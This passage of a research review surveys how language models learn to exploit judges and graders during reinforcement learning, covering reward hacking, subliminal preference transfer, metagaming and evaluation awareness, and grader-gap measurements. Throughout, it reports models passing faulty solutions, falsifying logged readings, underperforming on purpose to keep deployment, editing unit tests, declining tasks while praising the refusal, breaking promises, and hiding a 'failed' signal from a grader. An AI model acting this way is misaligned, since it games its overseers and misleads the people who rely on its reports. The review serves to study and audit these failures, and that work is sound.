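A model generalises from a judge's errors when it can detect what they have in common. The form of an answer is always detectable, and learning a judge's preference for a certain form can even help. One judge led Llama to answer the questions in one dataset in full sentences, and Llama correctly answered a third of those it had previously got wrong. *QUBRIC* (2026) found a less useful example in open-ended tasks, where one judge rewarded longer responses and more of the trained model's outputs reached the length limit.

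Replacing the judge with an answer key doesn't remove the problem. On one dataset, the key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because their wording didn't match the key's. Llama then abstained on 70% of new questions, and Qwen answered "I don't know" to everything in four of six runs. The automatic checks in the DeepMind critique training could have a similar effect if they often rejected correct answers of one kind.

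These results come from short answers and from students kept close to their starting point by a penalty for drifting. Yue and Vance tried one task that involved refusing requests, but the judges' rejections didn't cluster there, so the question remained open. They also never asked a student to predict its judge's verdicts. A student that refuses to name the capital of Yugoslavia may have no representation of a judge. A critique that explained a rejection might have kept the rule narrower, or it might have made the rule explicit and spread it faster.

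### Preferences that travel through scores

A judge can also transmit a preference that has nothing to do with the text it scores. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B write lists of numbers. They told a second copy of the model, the judge, that it loved a certain animal, then labelled the lists that this instruction made most probable as preferred and the least probable as rejected. After training on these labels, the first copy favoured the animal more in multiple-choice questions, and when the labels were reversed, it favoured the animal less. The effect was weakest for pandas, and the results were not fully consistent across animals. The training data contained no critiques, only which of two lists the judge preferred.

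Magistrali and colleagues subtracted a neutral judge's scores to isolate the bias. In ordinary training, a judge's quirks are mixed with everything else that affects its scores. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, trained students on the full score. The students, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, wrote invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student that had a favourite animal, and the reward was how probable the text was under that copy. Kim and Choi compared runs whose judges favoured different animals. Students shifted towards their judge's favourite in 17 of 46 combinations, after correcting for the number of tests. In both cases they tried, the shift disappeared when they removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges.

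The effects were small. A shift of about average size changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the answers the students gave shifted in only two combinations. No combination met the criterion when the judge came from another model family, and none of 16 combinations with larger judges met it either. Kim and Choi also tried judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of twelve combinations showed a shift at the end of training, but two of those shifts were away from the judge's preference.

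The judge may not need to be closely related to the student model when the data is chosen on purpose. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), preference pairs selected for a hidden effect made several different student models more sycophantic.

In all these cases the student acquired the preference itself, which isn't the same as knowing what the judge prefers. A student could come to favour elephants and still be unable to predict the choices of a judge that favours them. An auditor should therefore test separately what the model prefers and what it expects the judge to prefer.

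### Whether the gains survive another judge

If a model has learned one judge's peculiarities, its scores should fall when a different judge scores its work. If they don't fall, either the work has improved or the judges share a weakness. Telling which is true requires a check that doesn't rely on a judge's opinion.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used such a check. Qwen3 4B solved school mathematics problems and judged its own solutions, giving verdicts without critiques, and training favoured the solutions it accepted. A required answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of solutions, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then had other models judge the wrong solutions.

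| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

The new errors fooled every judge more often, so the model had learned more than Qwen's quirks. It is harder to say how much of the increase was specific to Qwen, the training judge. Llama's rate of accepting wrong solutions rose by only 9 points. Gemma's rose by 15, but Gemma had already accepted so many that this was about two thirds of the possible rise, almost as large a share as for Qwen. Requiring Qwen, Gemma and Llama all to accept a solution still let through 55% of the wrong ones.

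These results seem to conflict with Yue and Vance's finding that rewarded wrong answers don't carry over to questions outside the training set. The likely explanation is that a worked solution leaves much more room for style than a trivia answer of a few words. Zhou's model learned to write short, tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, a style it can use on any problem.

A model has less room for this kind of reward hacking as it improves, because the judge's acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the models could reason before answering and got 76% to 88% of answers right, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Requiring the judge to give its own answer before assessing the solution cut its acceptance of wrong solutions from 71.9% to 1.2%. This change also worked when the judge supplied the training reward.

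Judges can share weaknesses on open-ended tasks as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and used the small judges' scores to train other models. Models trained with a small judge that scored without reasoning eventually earned almost full marks from it but scored poorly with the larger judge. Models trained with a small judge that had learned to reason by training on the larger one's written reasoning scored well with both.

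When the researchers read the outputs behind this apparent improvement, they found that a trained Llama 3.1 8B was declining the tasks and adding text that praised its own refusals. It also beat a baseline model about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so this doesn't show that the behavior would work on every developer's judges.

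Agreement between two judges is a poor guide to whether they share a weakness that a model can exploit. A small judge trained without a larger judge's reasoning agreed with the larger judge almost as well as a small judge trained with that reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But models trained with the first small judge did badly under the larger judge, while models trained with the second fooled it. An auditor can't assume that a model has learned nothing about a new judge just because that judge wasn't used in its training.

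### Learning the rubric or learning the judge

Developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each question, and reward the model for the criteria it meets. Researchers can then compare what the judge was supposed to reward with what it did reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Qwen received only scores, and three frontier models from different companies then checked the results.

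Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met by the student. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. The student seems mainly to have exploited weaknesses common to model judges.

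Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how far the student had absorbed the rubric itself. They had it write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated

gap = average per token of [ln p(answer | question) − ln p(answer | question, rubric)].

The gap is negative at first because these answers are less probable without the rubric. It approaches zero as the student learns to write without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, the gap closely tracked the frontier models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training while the judge's scores kept rising. The student had apparently learned what it could from the rubric and was now benefiting from the judge's mistakes. Measuring the gap with a description of a judge's preferences in place of the rubric would test what a critique-trained model has learned from its judge,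 and would take little compute.

A stronger judge doesn't guarantee better answers if the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with the strong judge, the frontier models preferred the trained student's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and the student learned to include more.

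More accurate judges seem harder to exploit. Across twelve pairings of judge and student in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's accuracy and how much it was fooled was −0.69, though that estimate is very uncertain with so few pairings. Even seeing the correct answer doesn't fully protect a judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a judge that could see the correct answer, and the model's true performance still collapsed partway through. A penalty that steered training away from sharp peaks in the reward prevented the collapse.

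Critiques can also affect a model that never reads them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges write a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all, and gave the model in training only the score. In 12 of 16 comparisons, a stronger external grader gave the best average score to the models whose judge wrote the critique after the verdict. The differences were small, but a study of critique training needs to control for them, because a judge's scores may change if it writes critiques for one model and not for the other.

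### When a model knows in words what its judge likes

A model that gets only scores must produce an answer that exploits a judge's weakness by chance before it can learn to do so, because RL can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with a judge that accepted any answer with a certain formatting fault. One model began to exploit the fault after about 300 accepted examples. Another produced the fault only five times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to use it.

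A model can also learn about its judge from written information, including preferences that its own training never rewarded. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues first taught a model about errors in the reward models that score assistants, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also did other things that it believed reward models rated highly, including some that its training had never rewarded. Four teams audited the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it, and three discovered its hidden objective.

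This model had learned about its evaluators and acted on that knowledge, whereas Yue and Vance's students may only have learned which questions to avoid. The difference matters for critique training because critiques are also written information from an evaluator. A comment that an essay needs more vivid detail could lead a model to try a pattern it would rarely have tried by itself. If the critic's preferences match those of the judge that sets the reward, as they might in Song and colleagues' training on creative writing, the model could learn both what the judge prefers and that providing it earns more reward.

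## Reasoning about graders and recognising evaluations

The model in Anthropic's hidden-objective study learned what reward models rate highly from training documents that described reward models' errors. Other models have started to reason about graders during ordinary RL. Most of the evidence for this comes from developers who examined their own models' written reasoning or internal states, and none comes from a study of critique training. An auditor can use it mainly as a baseline for what to expect without critiques, since a critique-trained model may reason about graders for the same reasons other models do.

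### Metagaming and evaluation awareness

Metagaming is reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the story of the task. The term comes from tabletop games, where players can use knowledge that their characters lack. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to answer questions without running code. The model reasoned that someone might inspect the conversation and see any code it ran, and decided to obey. In another test, it considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and what they would catch.

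Evaluation awareness is narrower than metagaming, because it requires the model to recognise a test. A model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is in training, a test or real use. A metagaming model may also be wrong about the grader. For example, it could recognise a test of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

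Reasoning about graders and recognising evaluations can be hard to distinguish. In one chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), the model guessed how a program might score its reply and called its situation both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it difficult in some scenarios to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

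A model is metagaming when it reasons about what hidden score lies behind a critique, but not when it reasons about what the critic meant, because the critique is part of the conversation. An auditor who reads a critique-trained model's reasoning should count the two separately, because the training is supposed to encourage only the second.

### How it grew in o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its capability RL, before any safety training, and used another model to flag relevant passages in its chains of thought. On alignment tests, the share of chains of thought in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this RL included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on hard engineering tasks, so o3 hadn't started to call everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task.

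In a test that tempts the model to falsify logged readings, metagaming increased steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention a grader, therefore doesn't explain the rise.

The incentives in the task did matter. In one version of a test, the model was told that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and in a second version, that a score *below* the threshold would. Across many definitions of awareness, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a significant increase during training only in the first version, where doing well would block deployment. The model was evidently not just repeating a stock phrase about evaluations. An auditor could therefore miss this reasoning by testing a critique-trained model only on tasks where the best answer also has the best consequences for the model.

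RL seems to have changed how often o3 raised the subject of testing more than how well it could recognise a test. Over the same stretch of training, the model did not get significantly better at telling transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Likewise, if a model talked more about graders after critique training, that would be weak evidence that it had learned anything new about them.

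The model's vocabulary also shifted. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training but became more common later, and more of their uses referred to something outside the story. The model also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests that the researchers studied most closely, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot such terms. A simple search for "grader" or "test" would miss many of these passages, and more of them at later checkpoints, so it would understate the growth.

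Metagaming alone is weak evidence of how a model will act. In one test, the model filled in a private survey about its future powers and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over training, it reasoned more about oversight and considered more theories of what the test rewarded, but it falsified its answers about as often at the end as at the start. The grader gap that Højmark and colleagues measured tests more directly whether behaviour follows such beliefs.

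OpenAI's results show that a model doesn't need critique training to start reasoning about graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw the same growth in more recent RL runs. In one experiment, reasoning about rewards increased when they gave more capability training to models that had already had safety training. Developers often apply critique training to such finished assistants, as the DeepMind team did with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An increase in grader reasoning after critique training would therefore be unsurprising even if the critiques contributed nothing, so a study of it also needs the copy trained without critiques. Klissarov and colleagues' model trained on single attempts could serve as a rough control if someone searched both models' reasoning for mentions of graders.

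Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that reasoning about graders grows because it helps earn reward on many kinds of tasks. If they are right, critiques should increase it mainly when the same judge writes the critiques and scores the answers, since thinking about the judge can then earn more reward than thinking about the problem.

### After safety training

The released o3 had also been through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared it with a checkpoint from late in the capability RL and found no consistent change in metagaming:

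| What the test looks for | Metagaming late in capability RL | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Falsifying logged readings | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly to avoid losing deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

The log test looks like a success, particularly because the model's falsifications also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the last test, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming rose too.

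A model's written reasoning can show less metagaming even if the model metagames as much as before. Safety training rewards a model for not falsifying logs, whatever its reason. A model that falsified logs because it expected the grader to approve could earn the new reward just by changing what it expects the grader to approve. Once it had learned what this kind of test rewards, it would need little written reasoning about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that they can't yet distinguish such a model from one that has come to act well for the intended reasons.

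Training can also discourage a model from writing such thoughts down. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. When a grader has access to the reasoning, RL can favour reasoning that scores well, regardless of what the model then does. Critique training carries the same risk if the critic or judge reads the student's private reasoning along with its answer.

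Written reasoning may become less useful to auditors in any case. When one model monitors another, it typically reviews the other model's actions together with the text that model uses to plan them, as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains. AISI, which tests frontier models before release, has been tracking the properties that make this monitoring possible. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

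The high rates in OpenAI's table come from tests that researchers built to tempt a model. In ordinary use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its own staff and Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Critique training in plain tutoring conversations might therefore produce few mentions of graders, even if it had changed what the model would do in a more tempting situation.

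### Recognising tests in open models

OpenAI has not released o3's checkpoints, but outside researchers can study open models at each stage of training. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) asked whether six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters represent the difference between a test and real use, and whether their outputs mention it.

To measure how each model represents being evaluated, the researchers compared its internal state on 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They took the average difference as a direction and scored other prompts by their position along it. This kind of measurement is called a *probe*. They then tested whether the probe could separate real user messages from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. At the best layer of every model,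 a randomly chosen benchmark question scored as more test-like than a randomly chosen user message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At several other layers, the probe did worse than guessing. Benchmark questions also differ from user messages in subject and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences.

Heidari and colleagues sampled three replies to each of 1,000 MASK questions. A judge scored each reply for expressed awareness of being tested, from 0 (none) through 1 (weak or ambiguous) and 2 (explicit) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of replies scored 0.

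They repeated both measurements on four checkpoints of the two OLMo 3 models. The final one, called Think, has had training in reasoning.

| Checkpoint | 7B, any sign of awareness | 7B, score of 2 or 3 | 32B, any sign of awareness | 32B, score of 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
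| Think | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

Mentions rose after supervised fine-tuning, and again in the larger model's Think version, but the whole increase came from weak or ambiguous remarks. Clear statements were, if anything, more common in the base models, though even the highest figure was only about 16 replies out of 3,000. The open checkpoints therefore show no rise comparable to the tenfold one in o3. That may be because the models are weaker, because their training included less RL, or because MASK gives them less reason to think about a grader than OpenAI's tests do.

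The probe already worked on the base models and improved after supervised fine-tuning. The probe's direction hardly changed after that, with a similarity of at least 0.998 out of 1 between later checkpoints. Some ability to recognise tests, like some ability to judge a speaker's credibility, seems to exist before a model becomes an assistant.

Heidari and colleagues also found that the probe hardly predicted which questions would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. The correlations were low partly because mentions were so rare that even a perfect probe could reach a rank correlation of only about 0.4 in the model with the most mentions and 0.07 in the one with the fewest. Every question also came from the same benchmark, so the probe had to rank tests against other tests. These limits don't explain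 as easily why random directions did better, and that result suggests that an auditor shouldn't use such a probe to estimate what a model will say, or use what a model says to estimate what the probe would show.

The direction can still influence what models say. When the researchers pushed a model's internal state towards the test-like side, the judge's scores rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model and checkpoint. In OLMo 3 the effect grew at each stage of training, even at stages that barely changed the direction itself. Training can apparently make a model rely more on a distinction it could already draw. Researchers studying critique training could miss this change if they looked only for a new internal representation of tests or graders.

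### Grader awareness in Anthropic's models

Anthropic has looked for reasoning about graders that its models never write down, using a tool that translates a snapshot of a model's internal activity into a short text description. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic checks them using other methods, including probes.

Anthropic reported two cases from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model used macros although the instructions forbade them, and added an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. A tool that describes the model's state mentioned a "compliance marker" meant for potential checkers at that point, but nothing the model wrote mentioned grading. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning had caused the behaviour.

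In a later model, such reasoning also appeared in writing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than Anthropic had noticed in earlier models, and in roughly 0.1% of episodes it speculated about satisfying a grader in a way that departed from the purpose of the task. For example, when an early version had to add a post to a business's scheduling tool, it wrote "So the grader probably checks" and listed the features the post should have, although nothing in the task mentioned grading. According to *41 days*, a newsletter article about the card, Anthropic found unwritten reasoning about graders in about 5% of training episodes.

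Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training, but it did not see clear cases of such open speculation in the final model. The final model also misled users less than its predecessors did. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review the assessment, and its review included the objection that no evaluation had tested specifically for gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

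Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports a study of coding tasks from training, using a version of the model that differs from the released one. Anthropic translated the model's internal state at 50 random points in each transcript, and a Claude model then judged whether the translations showed that the model was aware of a grader without saying so in the text. Most of this unstated awareness was *nominal*, meaning that the model only registered that a grader existed. Some was *exploitative*, meaning that the model was working out how its actions would look to the grader.

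Both kinds of awareness were more common in the tasks where Anthropic thinks a model-based grader is most open to exploitation, and the exploitative kind occurred almost only there. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports hidden awareness in about 24% of training episodes in these tasks and exploitative awareness in about 6%. In these tasks, both kinds increased as training went on, as did flags from a monitor that searched the written reasoning for references to nonexistent instructions. The monitor caught far fewer episodes.

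These results fit the idea that models learn about their graders mainly when a judge's opinion determines the reward. The groups of tasks also differ in their prompts and aims, so the judge may not be the cause. If it is, critique training should produce more grader awareness when the reward comes from a judge than when it comes from an answer key, whether or not the critiques have any effect.

Anthropic also suppressed the internal directions associated with grader awareness. In its messages to users, the model then less often flagged minor choices as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. Its training reward also fell, while the substance of its solutions changed little. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn during RL which styles of presentation a grader scores highly, and use them to earn reward.

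Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of real internal use. It then edited training prompts to look more like real use, which reduced the three habits and the reward but lowered grader awareness only modestly. The habits must therefore also depend on other features of the prompt, so an auditor who sees them in a critique-trained model can't take them as proof that the model is reasoning about a grader.

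### Which measure of test awareness to trust

Most of Anthropic's evidence on evaluation awareness comes from automated audits, in which one model puts another through invented situations and looks for bad behaviour. In the audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested, though the model mostly did not express it in writing. In real coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%, or seven turns out of roughly 2,700.

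For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures: probes, the translated internal states, and the model's own answer when asked afterwards how likely the conversation was to have been a test. All three distinguished audits from real use and rose when the scenario was more suspicious, but they agreed only weakly on which transcripts showed the most awareness. The most useful disagreement was over audits that Anthropic had built from real coding sessions. The probes scored these about the same as genuine sessions, while the other two measures scored them markedly higher, so an auditor with only the probes would have concluded that the model couldn't tell the difference.

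The figures for later models use another scale. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means a judge linked the model's internal sense that it was being tested to a specific choice it made. These percentages aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counted turns and required no such link. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic reports almost nothing about how the awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did.

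In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. The line could also have worked as a reminder to behave well. Still, two closely related models responded very differently to it, which is another reason to compare a critique-trained model with its own starting checkpoint.

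### Feedback as a cue

We have found no study linking evaluation awareness to feedback or to training over several turns, though one may exist. The closest evidence is a single incident from Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 4.8 in internal use. Opus was working in a program where a second model, the grader, decided whether the job was finished. When the grader found signs of failing tests, the program told Opus to keep going. Opus opened the script that produced the message, concluded that the grader was wrong to reject its work, and tried to keep the word "failed" out of the part of the transcript that the grader could see.

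This is evaluator modelling in response to feedback, and the model acted on it. It happened during use rather than in training, and Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare, so it can't show what practice with critiques does. But the set-up resembles critique training with a judge. The grader's message gave no reason for judging the goal unmet, the model thought the message was mistaken, and the same grader controlled whether the task could end. If the message had given a reason the model could check, the model could have worked on that instead of studying the grader.

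Critique training could also teach a model to recognise when it is being trained. In the DeepMind method, the teacher gives feedback only after a wrong answer, and seems to know the solution but never reveals it. Few real users behave like that, so after thousands of such conversations a model might treat a hint in this style as a sign that it is in an exercise with a hidden answer key. It could learn this without learning anything about the critic's preferences.

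Anthropic's earlier models offer some evidence that training material can have this effect. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the company as having removed parts of its training that "accidentally encouraged this kind of reasoning", meaning reasoning about being in a test. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, so removing such material may not be enough. An auditor could check for the effect in critique training by giving a model the same correction in the teacher's style and in a real user's style, then comparing how often the model shows signs of suspecting a test.

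## Measuring whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

A model can suspect that someone is grading it and still behave as it would have anyway. To find out whether it acts on its beliefs about the grader, a researcher has to change those beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, developed a way to do this. Auditors can use it to measure reward-seeking, but the work doesn't show whether critiques cause reward-seeking.

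### Why simpler measurements fail

A model's written reasoning does not always show whether a belief about the grader determined its action. On tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late checkpoint of o3 wrote about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions that seemed aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. If these labels, which were assigned by a model, are correct, at least 7% of transcripts contained such an action without any mention of satisfying a grader. Even when o3 mentioned a grader, it often considered several theories of what the test was for, and it was hard to tell which of them had determined its action.

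Another approach is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In an example from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. A late o3 checkpoint reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Such prompts can detect reward-seeking, but they are a poor way to measure its extent. The model may not believe the stated preference, or may suspect a test and give the answer it thinks the tester wants. When a prompt gave GPT-5.5 opposite preferences for the grader and for OpenAI's leadership, it wondered whether this was a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". A model that sides with the leadership because it suspects such a trap is still trying to please a grader, even though it looks loyal.

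Højmark and colleagues tried this approach on short programming tasks. With the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader's coding style by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When they added one line of metadata naming the task "subtle_bug", the differences were −9 and −5 points.

The prompts also failed to show an increase in reward-seeking between the early and late o3 checkpoints. The researchers count this as a failure of the approach because they expected RL to increase reward-seeking and their own method found that it had. That argument is partly circular. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is better evidence against the approach, since a sound measurement shouldn't change sign because of one irrelevant line.

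### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead change a model's beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*, which means training it on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a claim as fact. Nothing in the later test then mentions the claim. Their method works as follows:

1. The researchers pick a harmless choice of coding style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a loop.
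2. They describe a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as the users, prefers loops. They also describe the reverse.
3. A language model expands each description into about 9,200 documents, half of them about each authority.
4. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

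The documents describe only what the authorities prefer. If they also described AI systems following those preferences, the copies might simply imitate them.

The researchers added the second authority because early trials, which taught models about only one, had a problem. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that an invented EU regulation required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and used them. Similarly, a model that learns only that graders reward comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Belief transfer can't explain a move towards the grader's style if the model has learned that users want the opposite.

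The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = R(grader: f, other: not f) − R(grader: not f, other: f)

R is the share of answers that use style f, and the brackets show what each authority prefers according to that copy's documents. For example, suppose the copy whose grader rewards comprehensions uses them in 70% of answers, and the copy whose grader rewards loops uses comprehensions in 45%. The gap is 25 points, which means the model follows the grader's preference more than the users'. If the two rates were swapped, the gap would be −25, and the model would be following the users' preference more.

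Percentage points understate changes in a style that is already very common. In another invented example, a rise from 90% to 98% is only 8 points, but it multiplies the odds of using the style by 5.4, whereas the rise from 45% to 70% multiplies them by 2.9. The main results therefore use the logarithm of this odds ratio, which is 1.69 for the rise from 90% to 98% and 1.05 for the rise from 45% to 70%.

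To interpret these gaps, suppose that learning the grader's preference shifts the log-odds by a towards the grader's style, that learning the other authority's preference shifts them by d towards that authority's style, and that the two effects add. The gap is then 2(a − d). Anything that makes comprehensions more common in both copies cancels out, including the fact that the documents discuss them. A gap of zero means either that the model ignores both authorities or that it gives them equal weight.

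### What changed in o3

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability RL, before any safety training. They used three coding styles and four authorities: OpenAI's code grader, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law as a control. Testing every pair of authorities in both directions required 36 fine-tuned copies per checkpoint. Each copy took 14 coding tests. Ten of these included a dilemma, such as whether to disable an oversight monitor, but the researchers assessed only the code's style.

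Averaged over the 14 tests, the grader's lead over each of the three other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints, with an estimated probability of an increase of 1.000 in each case. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although users probably gained slightly on EU law (0.980). The growth in the grader's lead varied across tests. The probability that its lead over users increased was 1.000 on short Python tasks but only 0.171 on a set of ethical dilemmas.

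These probabilities account for the limited number of answers but not for differences between training runs, because the researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results differed by at most 6 points, though the runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

Højmark and colleagues take the flat pairings as evidence that o3 had not simply become more responsive to beliefs about authorities in general. In the simple model, though, if o3 had become twice as responsive to every authority, a and d would both double, and so would any gap between them. Two authorities with equal weight would still have a gap of zero. The flat pairings therefore can't rule out a general increase that widened an existing gap in the grader's favour.

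Later checkpoints also recalled the documents more often in their reasoning, which could have widened the gap. When the researchers counted only answers that recalled a preference correctly, the average gap still grew (with a probability of at least 0.997). However, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on the ten added tests met this condition. The gap also grew when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning. Whatever the cause, the late checkpoint was more likely to do what it believed the grader rewarded when someone else wanted the opposite.

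The researchers then applied the method to honesty. In one test, a model could get the access it needed only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

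| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After RL, o3's honesty depended much more on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. When it did believe this, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so RL had not made o3 uniformly less honest. The same pattern appeared in a test that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports. The documents described dilemmas much like the promise test, which probably made the new beliefs easy to apply there. The gap could be smaller in less familiar situations.

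### Models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance what o3 is trying to satisfy, so Højmark and colleagues also tested models whose training made this fairly clear. Redwood Research had trained two of these models with RL on programming tasks where unit tests decided the reward, and both had learned to edit the tests. On short Python tasks, the grader gap for comprehensions, averaged over the three other authorities, was 33 points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in Redwood's version. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

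Redwood had separately noticed that its gpt-oss model learned to seek reward faster than its Kimi model and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the difference. The documents were also about OpenAI's grader, which may be less relevant to Kimi, a model from another company. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than that one behaviour. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b's 33 points show that a released model can lean towards the grader without this kind of training.

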